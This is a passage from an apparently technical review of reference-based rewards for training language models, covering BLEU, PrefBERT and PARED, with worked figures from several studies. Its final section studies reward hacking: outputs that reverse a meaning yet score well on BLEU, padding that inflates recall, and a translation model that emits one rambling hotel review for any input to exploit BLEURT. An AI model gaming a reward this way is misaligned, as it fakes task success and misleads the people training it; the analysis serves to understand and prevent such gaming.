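If the reference contains "apology", "deadline" and "Friday" once each, an output with the same three words in the same order scores 1. An output that contains the sequence twice has six occurrences of these words, three of which match, so it scores 0.5. The average score over the key points makes up half of the reward. The other half comes from small programs, also written by GPT-4o mini, that check features such as length and formatting.

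On both Qwen models, this reward beat the reward model by more than two points. It also beat SFT, which was trained on ten times as many answers, by about one point. It needs more preparation than BLEU, since a language model must process every reference in advance and the main experiments used three references per prompt. But the result suggests that BLEU's way of comparing texts limited it in this study, and that a reference answer can still supply a good reward.

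### Which prompts and which references

Prompt selection mattered a great deal for BLEU. Chang and colleagues trained the 7B model on four different sets of 1,000 prompts, starting each time from an average of 34.3:

| Prompts | Average after training with BLEU |
|---|---|
| Easy (highest BLEU before training) | 33.4 |
| Medium | 38.8 |
| Random | 40.7 |
| Hard (lowest BLEU before training) | 45.3 |

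The paper describes BLEU as improving the model in all four cases, but the policy trained on easy prompts ended 0.9 points below its starting model. On an easy prompt, the model's answers already resemble the reference, so it has little to learn from the comparison. Training with the reward model worked equally well without selecting prompts by BLEU. When the 5,000 prompts with the lowest reward-model scores were used instead, the resulting 7B policy scored 45.8, practically the same as with the BLEU selection.

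Selecting hard prompts adds to the cost because it requires a reference for every prompt in the pool. BLEUBERI needed 50,000 references to select 5,000 prompts for training. Those references came with a public dataset, but at $0.50 to $1.00 per human-written answer, the low estimate from the annotation budgets, a new pool of this size would cost $25,000 to $50,000. References for 5,000 random prompts would cost $2,500 to $5,000. Jiang and colleagues' results with random prompts are therefore closer to what a developer could expect when references are expensive.

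Model-written references are much cheaper. For all 50,000 prompts, DeepSeek-V3 cost $23, o4-mini $92 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet $237. Chang and colleagues trained the 7B model on the hardest 1,000 prompts with each set in turn:

| References | Average length in the pool (tokens) | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 dataset | – | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | – | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 400 | 42.9 |
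| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 300 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat version) | – | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 670 | 34.6 |

Using the dataset's own answers as references, many of them written by people, gave the best result. This is some evidence that a model can learn from human-written references through a similarity reward. The RefAlign experiments did not provide such evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the team had trained separately with the human and the synthetic answers. The share of human answers among the hardest prompts may also differ from the 45.2% in the pool, because the selection favours references that look least like a language model's output.

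The strength of the model that wrote the references had surprisingly little effect. Training on references from Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a single graphics processor, gave scores within a point of training on Claude's. Gemini was the highest-ranked of these models, but its references brought almost no improvement. They averaged 670 tokens, while the policy could write only 512 during training, so it often could not avoid the brevity penalty. A developer who uses BLEU should probably pay more attention to the length of the references than to the strength of the model that wrote them.

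Agreement with users in the Arena test predicted these results poorly. Across the five reference models, agreement correlated at 0.34 with the trained policy's score. Chang and colleagues call this moderately strong, but with five points it could easily be chance. The average of BLEU and the reward model had agreed with users better than either alone, yet it produced a policy that scored 43.9, no better than the policy trained with BLEU alone. Reward models' accuracy on fixed answers was also only weakly linked to their success in training.

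The choice of metric hardly mattered either. With five references per prompt, BERTScore and BLEU both reached 44.2, so BERTScore's ability to recognise paraphrases brought no visible benefit. Combining BLEU with ROUGE-L gave 41.6. Making the policy write out its reasoning before answering reduced BLEU's result from 45.3 to 38.6.

### Factual accuracy

The team also checked the 7B policies' factual claims with VeriScore, an automatic tool that extracts the claims from an answer, looks each one up with a web search, and labels it supported or unsupported. Precision is the share of claims labelled supported. The final score, F1, combines precision with a recall term that reaches its maximum once an answer has a typical number of supported claims.

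| Questions | SFT: F1 / precision | Reward model: F1 / precision | BLEU: F1 / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (200 questions) | 45.0 / 57.2 | 60.7 / 56.0 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| LongFact (100) | 81.6 / 82.6 | 87.0 / 81.6 | 89.0 / 84.9 |
| AskHistorians (100) | 51.4 / 48.4 | 50.5 / 45.0 | 54.2 / 49.4 |

The policy trained with BLEU as the reward had the highest precision on all three sets and the highest F1 on all but FreshQA, where it virtually tied for first. A plausible reason is that names, dates and figures have few synonyms, so whether an output matches the reference on them depends on whether it gets them right. A reward model without a reference may give a confident mistake a high score.

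However, VeriScore does not check whether an answer is correct as a whole. In one example from the paper, the policies were asked for the age of the world's oldest verified living person. All three named Kane Tanaka and treated her as alive in 2023, although she had died in 2022. The BLEU policy added that she had lived through both world wars and the Great Depression and had seen many social changes. VeriScore marked at least 13 of that answer's 19 claims as supported, some of them near-duplicates, and accepted the statement that Tanaka is the oldest living person. The reward model's policy said she was the oldest as of October 2023. VeriScore extracted that claim twice in slightly different wordings, accepting one and rejecting the other. One example can't overturn averages over 400 questions, but it does mean that a lead of two to four points could come partly from phrasing and from true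 but irrelevant detail.

### Human judgements

Since a language model had judged all the benchmarks, two people also compared answers from the 7B policies trained with BLEU and with the reward model. They saw 120 pairs, 30 from each set of prompts, in random order and without the policies' names. The team removed opening words such as "Certainly!" and "Sure!", because each policy had a favourite that would have identified it. The first annotator rated the BLEU-trained policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second in 52.5%.

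Those percentages count every tie in BLEU's favour. If the annotators had called all 120 pairs a tie, BLEU would have scored 100%. The published figures allow a fairer count. The reward model's answer won 39 times with the first annotator and 57 times with the second, which makes 96 wins in 240 judgements. Both annotators had a clear preference on only 63 pairs, so each of the other 57 pairs received at least one tie. That leaves BLEU with at most

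240 − 96 − 57 = 87 wins

The reward model was therefore slightly ahead, by a margin small enough to be chance. This is compatible with Chang and colleagues' conclusion that the two policies are about equally good, but 120 pairs were too few to reveal a moderate difference.

The two annotators also disagreed often. On the 63 pairs without a tie, their Cohen's kappa was 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both picked each policy about half the time, they agreed on roughly two pairs in three. Both had co-authored the paper, although they had not set up the task or seen any outputs beforehand. A larger group of outside annotators would have made this a much stronger test.

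### What BLEU saves during training

Chang and colleagues report that BLEU can score answers up to 48 times as fast as the 8B reward model. One pass over 5,000 prompts with eight answers each requires 40,000 scores. At the paper's speeds for single answers, that takes:

| Scorer | Seconds per answer | Time for 40,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| SacreBLEU, a fast version of BLEU | 0.0008 | 32 seconds |
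| The version of BLEU used in training | 0.0048 | 3.2 minutes |
| 8B reward model | 0.0393 | 26 minutes |
| 27B reward model | 0.0732 | 49 minutes |

The factor of 48 is correct for SacreBLEU, but the training runs used a slower BLEU implementation, which is about eight times as fast as the reward model. Either version saves less than half an hour. Most of the work in GRPO is generating answers and updating the policy. The team's experiments took 1,357 hours in total on Nvidia GH200 processors. If that covered as many as 100 runs, the average run took almost 14 hours, and scoring with the 8B reward model would be about 3% of that time.

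The 26 minutes saved are worth about $0.76 at the $1.75 an hour that Raghavendra and colleagues paid for their graphics processor. A GH200 may cost more, but even at several times that rate the saving would be less than the $23 price of the cheapest set of new references. When the reward model is free to download, BLEU saves money only if the references are also free.

Memory may be the more valuable saving. The weights of an 8B model take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, and those of a 27B model about 54, on top of what GRPO already holds in memory. Chang and colleagues skipped training with the 27B reward model because they lacked the computing resources. BLEU needs no GPU memory. The usual BLEU programs run on the CPU, and *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls running them on every batch a major barrier to using BLEU as a reward. Here it took three minutes per run, which is hardly a barrier.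 For the 9.2 million answers in a run the size of *DeepSeekMath*, the slower version would need about 12 hours and SacreBLEU about two, if they scored one answer at a time.

### Why BLEU may work now

According to *TensorBLEU*, Ranzato and colleagues first used BLEU as a reward in 2015, to train text generators with REINFORCE. Chang and colleagues note that such attempts led to unstable training and poor output. They credit their own better results to stronger base models, good synthetic references and improved training algorithms. Their short training run may also have helped.

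BLEU works better as a reward when the base model is strong. A modern model's eight answers to a prompt are usually all fluent and on topic, so BLEU only needs to score the one with the right format or figure highest. A weaker model more often produces jumbles of matching phrases, which BLEU overrates. The 7B model gained more from BLEU than the 3B model, which fits this explanation, but the 3B model also gained less from the reward model, so it may simply be harder to improve. The study includes no model as weak as those of 2015, and Llama, the weakest it includes, had SFT before GRPO.

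The experiments directly test only one of these explanations, the choice of references. Changing the references while holding everything else constant lowered the result from 45.3 to 34.6, so unsuitable references are enough to make BLEU fail. Every reinforcement learning run used GRPO, so measuring how much the algorithm contributes would require a comparison with REINFORCE on the same models.

BLEUBERI also did not test longer training, and it lists training time among its limitations. The closest comparison is between its runs on 1,000 and 5,000 prompts, where the average score went from 45.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the reward and from 44.1 to 45.9 with the reward model. Both changes could be noise, but they give no sign that BLEU benefits from further training. A run of 1,250 updates may also be too short for the policy to find ways to raise its BLEU score without writing better answers.

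## PrefBERT and PARED, two small learned scorers that use reference answers

BLEU and BERTScore each apply a fixed rule to every pair of texts, so neither can learn that a wrong date matters more than an unusual opening. A full reward model can learn this, but it has billions of parameters and needs a large set of preference pairs. PrefBERT and PARED are small learned scorers that fall between these two approaches. PrefBERT, from June 2025, learns from quality ratings how to score an output against its reference answer. PARED, from July 2026, needs no ratings. It learns what distinguishes a collection of reference answers from the policy's own outputs, and rewards the policy for reducing the difference.

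### How PrefBERT scores an answer

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* introduced PrefBERT, a scorer built on ModernBERT. ModernBERT is an encoder, a language model that turns text into vectors and does not generate text. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the reward model in the same study.

The input is the reference answer and the output, joined into one text with a separator between them. ModernBERT condenses this text into a single vector h, and a final layer turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1:

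score = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w, the constant b and ModernBERT's parameters. PrefBERT processes the two texts together, so it can learn which differences matter, whereas BERTScore embeds them separately and then matches their tokens.

Each of the 19,000 training examples has a reference answer, an output and a rating s from 1 to 5. The target score is (s − 1)/4, so a rating of 1 becomes 0 and a rating of 4 becomes 0.75. Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted score and the target. The examples come from two public datasets, Prometheus-preference and MOCHA. Prometheus-preference has mostly long answers, and MOCHA's ratings measure correctness. The paper describes the ratings as human.

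PrefBERT does not receive the prompt, so if a user asks for exactly 66 words, the length of the reference is its only evidence of that requirement.

An earlier draft of the same paper, Liang, Li and colleagues' *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, gives an example with such a request. The prompt is an appeal to sign a petition to save *The Exorcist*, with an instruction to respond in 66 words. One answer argued in 688 words that nobody can "save" a work of fiction, while the other supported the petition in 58.

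| Scorer | 688-word answer | 58-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 3B reward model | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |

BERTScore and the reward model both score the worse answer higher. ROUGE-L ranks the two correctly, but only by 0.02. GRPO's normalisation would enlarge that gap, but a few chance word matches could reverse it. PrefBERT's wide gap is safer, although its score of 0.45 for the worse answer corresponds to a rating of 2.8, far above the human's rating of 1.

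### Four rewards compared

The PrefBERT team trained the chat versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B with GRPO, using a different reward in each run: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT or a 3B reward model called GRM. They also trained both models on the reference answers with SFT. The roughly 29,500 prompts came from ELI5, which has questions and answers from Reddit; LongForm, which pairs documents written by people with model-written instructions; and Alpaca, which has answers by an older OpenAI model.

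GPT-4, given the reference answer in its instructions, rated the answers to about 3,300 test prompts from 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors also rated a sample of the 3B policies' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 rating | 3B, GPT-4 rating | 3B, human rating | 3B, words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| SFT on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
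| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

In GPT-4's ratings, PrefBERT did as well as a reward model 20 times its size, and the 3B policy trained with it scored higher than the 7B chat model before training, which scored 3.69. Training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward made both models worse.

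Human raters ranked the policy trained with the reward model second to last, with answers averaging 710 words. GPT-4 rated this policy highest despite instructions to value conciseness, which the paper attributes to judge models' preference for long answers. The human raters placed both overlap policies well above the reward-model policy and about level with the untrained model.

PrefBERT's lead in the human ratings is hard to measure because the published figures are inconsistent. Its policy averaged 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5 on the three datasets, so its overall average cannot be the reported 3.36. An average near 3.5 would put it about 0.2 points ahead of ROUGE-L instead of 0.05. The sample may also have been smaller than the 150 prompts that the paper mentions. Several policies' shares of answers rated 4 or 5 match whole numbers out of 82, such as 37.8% (31/82) and 13.41% (11/82), and neither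 of these percentages is possible with 150 prompts. With 82 prompts, a difference of 0.05 is not meaningful, and a difference of 0.2 could be partly due to chance.

The raters may also have responded to presentation. Markdown formatting such as headings or lists appeared in 81% of the PrefBERT policy's answers, up from 29% before training, and the annotators often noted that such answers were easier to read. In one printed example, the prompt asks who Jagadeesh Kanna is. The reference, written by Qwen2.5 72B, describes a film actor, but the PrefBERT policy's answer describes the founder of an online furniture shop. The paper praises the policy's answer for depth and context and does not mention the contradiction, though the reference could also be wrong.

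### Why BLEUBERI came out differently

The GPT-4 ratings make overlap rewards look harmful, while Chang and colleagues found BLEU only slightly behind a reward model on their 7B policy. This is not a dispute between rival groups, since Yapei Chang, the first author of BLEUBERI, also worked on PrefBERT. The two experiments differ in almost every condition:

| | PrefBERT comparison | BLEUBERI |
|---|---|---|
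| Overlap rewards | ROUGE-L, BERTScore | mainly BLEU |
| Starting models | chat versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B | base versions of Qwen2.5 3B and 7B; Llama 3.1 8B after SFT |
| Prompts | about 29,500, not selected by difficulty | the 5,000 hardest of 50,000, mostly writing |
| References | Reddit answers, documents, older model answers | Tulu 3 answers, 45.2% by people in the full pool |
| Reward model | 3B | 8B |
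| Answers per prompt | 4 | 8 |
| Longest output in training | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Judge model | GPT-4 | GPT-4.1 mini |

The choice of judge accounts for part of the conflict. Human raters preferred the overlap policies to the reward model's policy in the PrefBERT comparison, and rated the two kinds about equal in BLEUBERI. Neither group saw the large advantage for the reward model that appeared in GPT-4's ratings. The length limit probably matters too. The 3B policy trained with the reward model was already writing 1,024 tokens, the maximum, by step 60, and a limit of 512 leaves less room for long responses.

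Results still conflict on whether an overlap reward improves a model at all. It clearly helped BLEUBERI's 7B base model, but not the chat models in the PrefBERT comparison.

The most likely explanation is that the chat models already wrote better answers than the references. SFT on those references lowered the 3B model's score from 3.59 to 2.59, whereas SFT improved both Qwen base models in BLEUBERI. An overlap reward would pull such a chat model back towards the references, which may also be why BLEU hurt Jiang and colleagues' Llama chat model. PrefBERT avoided this loss of quality with the same references, presumably because it had learned from its training ratings that an answer can score highly without repeating the reference.

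The effect of reference quality is hard to separate from the effect of the starting model's strength. The PrefBERT team acknowledge that many Reddit answers in ELI5 may be poor or wrong. With ROUGE-L, the 1.5B model lost 0.95 points on ELI5 but only 0.40 on Alpaca, as expected if bad references were the cause, but the 3B model lost 0.24 on both. Neither study trained a chat model on the Tulu 3 references with an overlap reward, or a base model on the Reddit answers, so the two causes have not been tested against each other.

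Model size may also contribute. Overlap rewards hurt the 1.5B model more than the 3B model here, and in BLEUBERI the 3B model gained less from BLEU than the 7B model did. Prompt selection is a less likely cause. BLEU improved the 7B model even on random prompts, so a lack of selection could shrink a gain but probably wouldn't turn it into a loss. The metric is also an unlikely cause, because BERTScore did as well as BLEU in BLEUBERI's training runs with five references, though BLEUBERI did not test ROUGE-L on its own. The number of answers per prompt and the choice of reward model are untested as explanations.

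The comparison suggests an inexpensive check before training, in which people or a judge model compare the policy's current answers with the references. If they already prefer the policy's answers in most cases, rewarding overlap with the references is likely to make the policy worse.

### PARED, a reward learned from demonstrations

PrefBERT needs outputs that someone has rated against references. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) use only the reference answers, which they call demonstrations. Their approach is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain examples of good behaviour.

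An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (2016), alternated between two steps. It trained a discriminator, a classifier that separates expert behaviour from the policy's behaviour, and then trained the policy to produce behaviour that the discriminator would classify as expert. For language models, Sun and van der Schaar trained a discriminator once in 2024 and used its scores only to select among finished answers. PARED keeps retraining the discriminator while the policy learns, and it restricts the discriminator to eight numbers per answer:

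- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from Gemma 3 27B acting as a judge model
- the length of the answer in tokens
- the answer's shares of five topics, which a statistical method derives from its vocabulary

The restriction is meant to stop the discriminator from succeeding by spotting a favourite phrase of whoever wrote the demonstrations, which it could do with access to the full text. Wiliński and colleagues also point to VARL, another 2026 method, in which discriminators working on whole stories exploited length and made training unstable.

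PARED adds the squares and pairwise products of the eight features, for 44 terms in all, and fits a logistic regression:

D = σ(w · terms + b)

reward = log D

D is the estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. An answer with D = 0.8 gets a reward of −0.22, and one with D = 0.2 gets −1.61. Because the features have names, a developer can see from the weights what the reward favours.

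After a first fit on demonstrations and answers from the starting model, each round of training has three steps:

1. The policy writes four answers to each prompt in the batch, and PARED computes their features.
2. PARED refits the discriminator. Half the weight goes to the original data, and the other half to the policy's answers from the last 30 steps and the demonstrations for the same prompts.
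3. Each new answer receives its reward, and GRPO updates the policy with a KL penalty.

If the loop succeeds completely, the demonstrations and the policy's answers have the same average on all 44 terms. The discriminator can then do no better than chance, every answer gets the same reward, and the policy can learn nothing more from that reward.

An experiment without refitting shows why step 2 matters. The first discriminator gave higher scores to longer answers. When it was kept frozen, the average answer from a policy that had already gone through SFT grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then the discriminator scored a random demonstration above a random policy answer in only 7.6% of comparisons. With refitting, the average ended at 648 tokens, because a discriminator refitted on overlong policy answers soon stops scoring longer answers as more like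 demonstrations. The policy trained with refitting won 84% of direct comparisons with the one trained on the frozen reward, excluding ties.

### Results for reranking and training

GPT-5.1 wrote the main demonstrations, so the policies did not imitate humans, despite the paper's title. GPT-5.1 answered each of 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child of about 9 to 13, with stricter safety instructions for the child. One policy served both audiences, with a separate discriminator for each.

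For reranking, the discriminators learned to separate these demonstrations from answers by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. On new prompts, a random demonstration outscored a random gpt-oss answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. The discriminators helped much less with choosing among gpt-oss's own answers. When a discriminator picked one of 16, a judge model preferred the pick to a random other answer in 54% of cases for adults, which could be chance, and 63% for children, excluding ties.

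Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much. One of their control tests points to another explanation. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, with and without the audience instructions, the discriminators ranked them correctly 68% of the time, against 88% in the main test with both audiences pooled. Much of their success in the main test probably came from telling two language models apart, which doesn't help to choose among answers by the same model.

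The team compared training with PARED to two other uses of the same material. DPO treated each demonstration as the preferred answer and a saved policy answer as the rejected one, so the pairs needed no labelling. The "direct" reward was the average of Gemma's helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the trained policy to the original chat model, excluding ties.

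| Training | Qwen2.5 3B, from chat model | Qwen2.5 3B, after SFT | Gemma 3 4B, from chat model | Gemma 3 4B, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 79.0% | – | 50.1% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

On Qwen, PARED after SFT gave the best result, so the demonstrations still contained useful information that imitation had not captured. Its lead over DPO is less certain, because the two were never compared directly and their confidence intervals overlap. On Gemma, PARED also improved on SFT, but the direct reward beat it by 14 points after SFT and by 17 without SFT. Learning from the demonstrations how to combine the features worked less well there than adding two of them together.

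In another test, with 4,000 general prompts and demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen's win rate was 71.7% when PARED training started from the chat model, 66.6% when it followed SFT, and 56.1% with SFT alone. Whether SFT should come first therefore depends on the data. All these win rates come from one judge model and could partly reflect its bias towards certain styles or lengths.

### What the features leave out

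PARED cannot reward a quality that none of its features measure. If two answers have the same length, topics and scores from Gemma, they get the same reward, even if one is kind and the other curt. Training can also make an omitted quality worse. If a curt style happens to raise the helpfulness score, only the KL penalty limits how far the policy shifts towards that style.

The experiment for children may contain an example. GPT-5.1 was instructed to use simple words and a friendly, supportive tone. The topic shares might reflect the simple vocabulary, but no feature specifically measures a supportive tone. Gemma is instructed to ignore politeness, empathy and tone when it scores helpfulness, and the harmlessness score covers only risk.

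SFT copies the whole text, including its tone. On the children's prompts, SFT won 85.8% of comparisons with the original Qwen model, while PARED without SFT won 68.7%. On the adults' prompts, PARED was slightly ahead, at 75.3% to 71.9%. This pattern would fit if the features missed part of what made the children's answers good, but no run included a feature for tone to test this directly.

Leaving out a feature can also be harmless. When the team removed length and kept refitting the discriminator, Qwen won 84.6% of comparisons whether it started from the chat model or from SFT. With length included, it won 72.1% from the chat model and 85.8% from SFT. The team judged the two sets of runs in separate batches, so small differences mean little, but nothing suggests that the policy needed length. Demonstrations can have many regularities that users don't care about, and every feature that captures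 one gives the policy something else to match.

A developer who chooses the features is therefore judging what people value, and does so once, whereas labellers make that judgement thousands of times. Developers can find a feature with too much influence by inspecting the weights, as happened with length. A missing feature has no weight to inspect, so people have to read the outputs to find it.

### The data each design still needs

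PrefBERT requires a reference answer for every training prompt, plus the 19,000 ratings used to train the scorer. If each rating costs $0.67, the same as a human preference label, the ratings cost about $12,700 in total. A developer who reuses the trained scorer avoids that cost, but may have to collect new ratings for a field where good answers look different.

PARED needs no ratings and fewer references. With 500 demonstrations, Qwen won 64.6% of comparisons when PARED training started from the chat model and 65.5% when it followed SFT, against 57.9% for SFT alone. Having experts write those 500 demonstrations at the $361 per task in *GDPval* would cost about $180,000. Unlike PrefBERT or a similarity reward, the fitted discriminator can score answers to prompts that have no reference, as it did in the reranking test.

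PARED's discriminator is tiny, but two of its features come from a large judge model, Gemma 3 27B. A run of 1,250 steps with 64 answers per step produces 80,000 answers, and Gemma has to process each one twice. At the speed that Chang and colleagues measured for a 27B reward model, this would take more than three hours. Gemma was very probably tuned on preference data before its release, so PARED still relies on older preference labels, even though it needs no new ones for the task.

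## How similarity rewards are gamed

Suppose that the reference answer is "the drug is safe for young children" and the policy writes "the drug is not safe for young children". The output contradicts the reference, yet it contains all seven of its words in the same order. It matches on 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 word pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 1 of 5 quadruples. Because it is longer than the reference, it escapes the brevity penalty:

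BLEU = (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.50

The output "young children can take this medicine safely" agrees with the reference, but the only words they share are "young children". Because they have no three-word sequence in common, the output's BLEU score is 0 without smoothing. One common form of smoothing adds 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction except the one for single words. This raises the true output's score to 0.23 and the false one's to 0.59. ROUGE-L recall is even more misleading, since it gives the false output a perfect 1 and the true one 2/7 (0.29).

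If GRPO sampled just these two outputs, their advantages would be +1 for the false one and −1 for the true one, so training would make the false statement more likely. Training would still not favour inserting "not" in general, since leaving it out raises the score to 1. BLEU also gives 0.81 to "the drug is safe for young kids", so a true answer scores higher than the false one if its wording is close to the reference. Because BLEU penalises unusual wording more than a reversed meaning, a policy can gain more reward by copying the reference's phrasing than by getting the content right.

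Adding references makes BLEU fairer to different wordings. If we add the true paraphrase as a second reference, it scores 1, while the false output stays at 0.50. But BLEU credits an n-gram that occurs in any of the references, so adding references can raise a false output's n-gram precision but never lower it. Suppose the second reference is instead "the drug is not dangerous for young children", which is also true. The false output now matches on all 8 words, 6 of 7 pairs, 4 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 quadruples, and its score rises to 0.69.

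### Why recall rewards padding

In BERTScore recall, each reference token takes its best match among the output's tokens. Let O be the tokens of an output and A some tokens added to its end. For every reference token aᵢ,

max over O and A of (aᵢ · o) ≥ max over O of (aᵢ · o)

because the best match in O is still available after the addition. None of the terms can fall, so their average can't fall either. Padding is free, and it pays whenever one of the added tokens happens to be a better match.

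If a reference has three tokens whose best matches in a three-token output have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, recall is 0.70. Precision and F1 are also 0.70 if the output's tokens have the same three values. If the output then gains ten tokens, one matching the third reference token at 0.7 and the other nine with best matches of 0.2, recall rises to 0.80. Precision falls to 0.35 and F1 to 0.49, so F1 penalises this kind of padding.

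The argument that added text cannot lower recall assumes that each token's embedding stays fixed, but in practice the embedding depends on the surrounding text. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026), which rewards a role-playing model with BERTScore F1, computes every embedding from the whole answer. Added text can therefore change the embeddings of earlier tokens and occasionally lower recall a little. ROUGE-L recall compares words instead of embeddings, so added text never lowers it.

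F1 is harder to exploit, but guessing can still pay. When an output of n items and a reference of m items have M matches,

F1 = 2M / (m + n)

Suppose an output with m items has M matches with a reference of n items, so its F1 is 2M / (m + n). If the policy adds an item with probability p of being a new match, the expected score becomes 2(M + p) / (m + n + 1), which is higher whenever p is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.6, for example, adding an item with a 31% chance of matching raises the expected score. A policy whose outputs match poorly can gain from guesses that are even less likely to be right.

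Repetition can also raise BERTScore's F1 because BERTScore precision, unlike BLEU, allows any number of output tokens to match the same reference token. In the example above, repeating the token that matches at 0.9 three more times would raise precision from 0.70 to 0.80 and F1 to 0.75, again assuming fixed embeddings. RefAlign used recall with a weak correction for length, and its answers grew longer, as one would expect from this arithmetic.

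### ROUGE as a target in summarisation

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward hacking of text metrics is older than the current generation of chatbots. The clearest comparison between ROUGE and a learned reward is in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

In one experiment with best-of-N sampling, a scorer picked the highest-scoring of N summaries for each post, and labellers compared its pick with the human-written reference summary. Raising N selects more strongly for a high score without changing the model, so training instability can't explain the outcome. As N rose, quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE as the scorer than with any of the reward models.

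ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries got better. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs written by supervised models. On pairs from a policy trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, the level of chance, while the reward models still agreed with labellers on 62%. So if a developer checks ROUGE against human choices before training, the result may no longer hold by the end of training.

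*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) helps explain why ROUGE, a respected metric, makes a poor reward. ROUGE ranks whole summarisation systems fairly well because errors on individual summaries tend to cancel out across a test set. But reinforcement learning depends on the individual scores, and on 2,500 summaries with human ratings, ROUGE could hardly identify the ones people liked. Most large summarisation datasets also have only one reference per document, so a good summary with a different emphasis has nothing to match. The researchers instead trained a reward on human ratings, and the resulting systems wrote summaries that people rated significantly higher.

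A learned reward can also detect small changes that reverse a meaning. The 2020 study swapped the roles of people in reference summaries, a change like turning "she lied to him" into "he lied to her". The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the original higher 97% of the time without a reference for comparison. It was less reliable when labellers had improved a summary by shortening it. It scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, whereas people preferred that version 76% of the time. Reward models also suffer from over-optimisation, so replacing ROUGE with one removes some weaknesses but introduces others.

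### Universal translations

Embeddings and training on human ratings were supposed to make metrics more sensitive to meaning. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a translation model trains on such metrics. The model first had ordinary supervised training, then minimum risk training, which broadly resembles GRPO. In minimum risk training, the model produces 12 candidate translations of a sentence, and training shifts probability towards those with better scores.

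One of the metrics, BLEURT, is a neural network trained on human ratings to compare a translation with a reference. When the team trained an English-to-German model on it, the BLEURT score rose by 15%, but the model often produced the same rambling German hotel review, whatever the English sentence was about. The review praised the location and the staff twice. Two versions of it, identical except for one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations.

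BLEURT gave the review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you". Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores well against any reference. Scoring each output against the reference for a different prompt would have revealed it. If those scores stay high, the reward no longer depends on what the user asked for.

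BARTScore failed in a similar way. It uses the probability that BART, a text-generating model, assigns to one text given another. A German-to-English model trained on BARTScore often produced the word "Mallorca!" over and over. Another, trained on only the recall form, which measures how probable the reference is given the translation, produced universal suffixes, endings that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score. The padding problem therefore isn't limited to metrics that match tokens one by one.

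The team suggests that the hotel review came from the training data, which contains many hotel reviews with nearly the same content, so the translation model could easily produce such sentences. BLEURT may have learned to score them too highly, because its own training data came partly from the same source. For BARTScore, the team points out that a probability-based metric gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate. Neither explanation was tested directly.

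Other metrics held up better. The table shows how much scores had changed in English-to-German translation by the time the training metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Metric used for training | Its own change | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET | Training steps to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% | 100 |
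| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +13% | 550 |
| UniTE, reference only | +19% | −32% | −12% | +3% | 400 |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | −435% | 5,750 |

COMET and UniTE, like BLEURT, are networks trained on human ratings, but using them as rewards caused no collapse. BLEU scores fell, perhaps because the model moved towards translations with the right meaning but different words from the reference. BLEURT caused no collapse in translation into English, so a learned metric can evidently be safe for one language and fail badly for another.

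Training barely raised BLEU or BERTScore, and in that sense they resisted gaming. For BLEU this is weak evidence of robustness, since Yan and colleagues had already picked the starting model for its high BLEU score. A metric that hardly moves also gives the model little to learn from. The team judged a metric mainly by whether the others rose or fell with it, and they acknowledge that this method would miss a flaw that several metrics share. COMET and UniTE build on the same language model, so they could well share a flaw.

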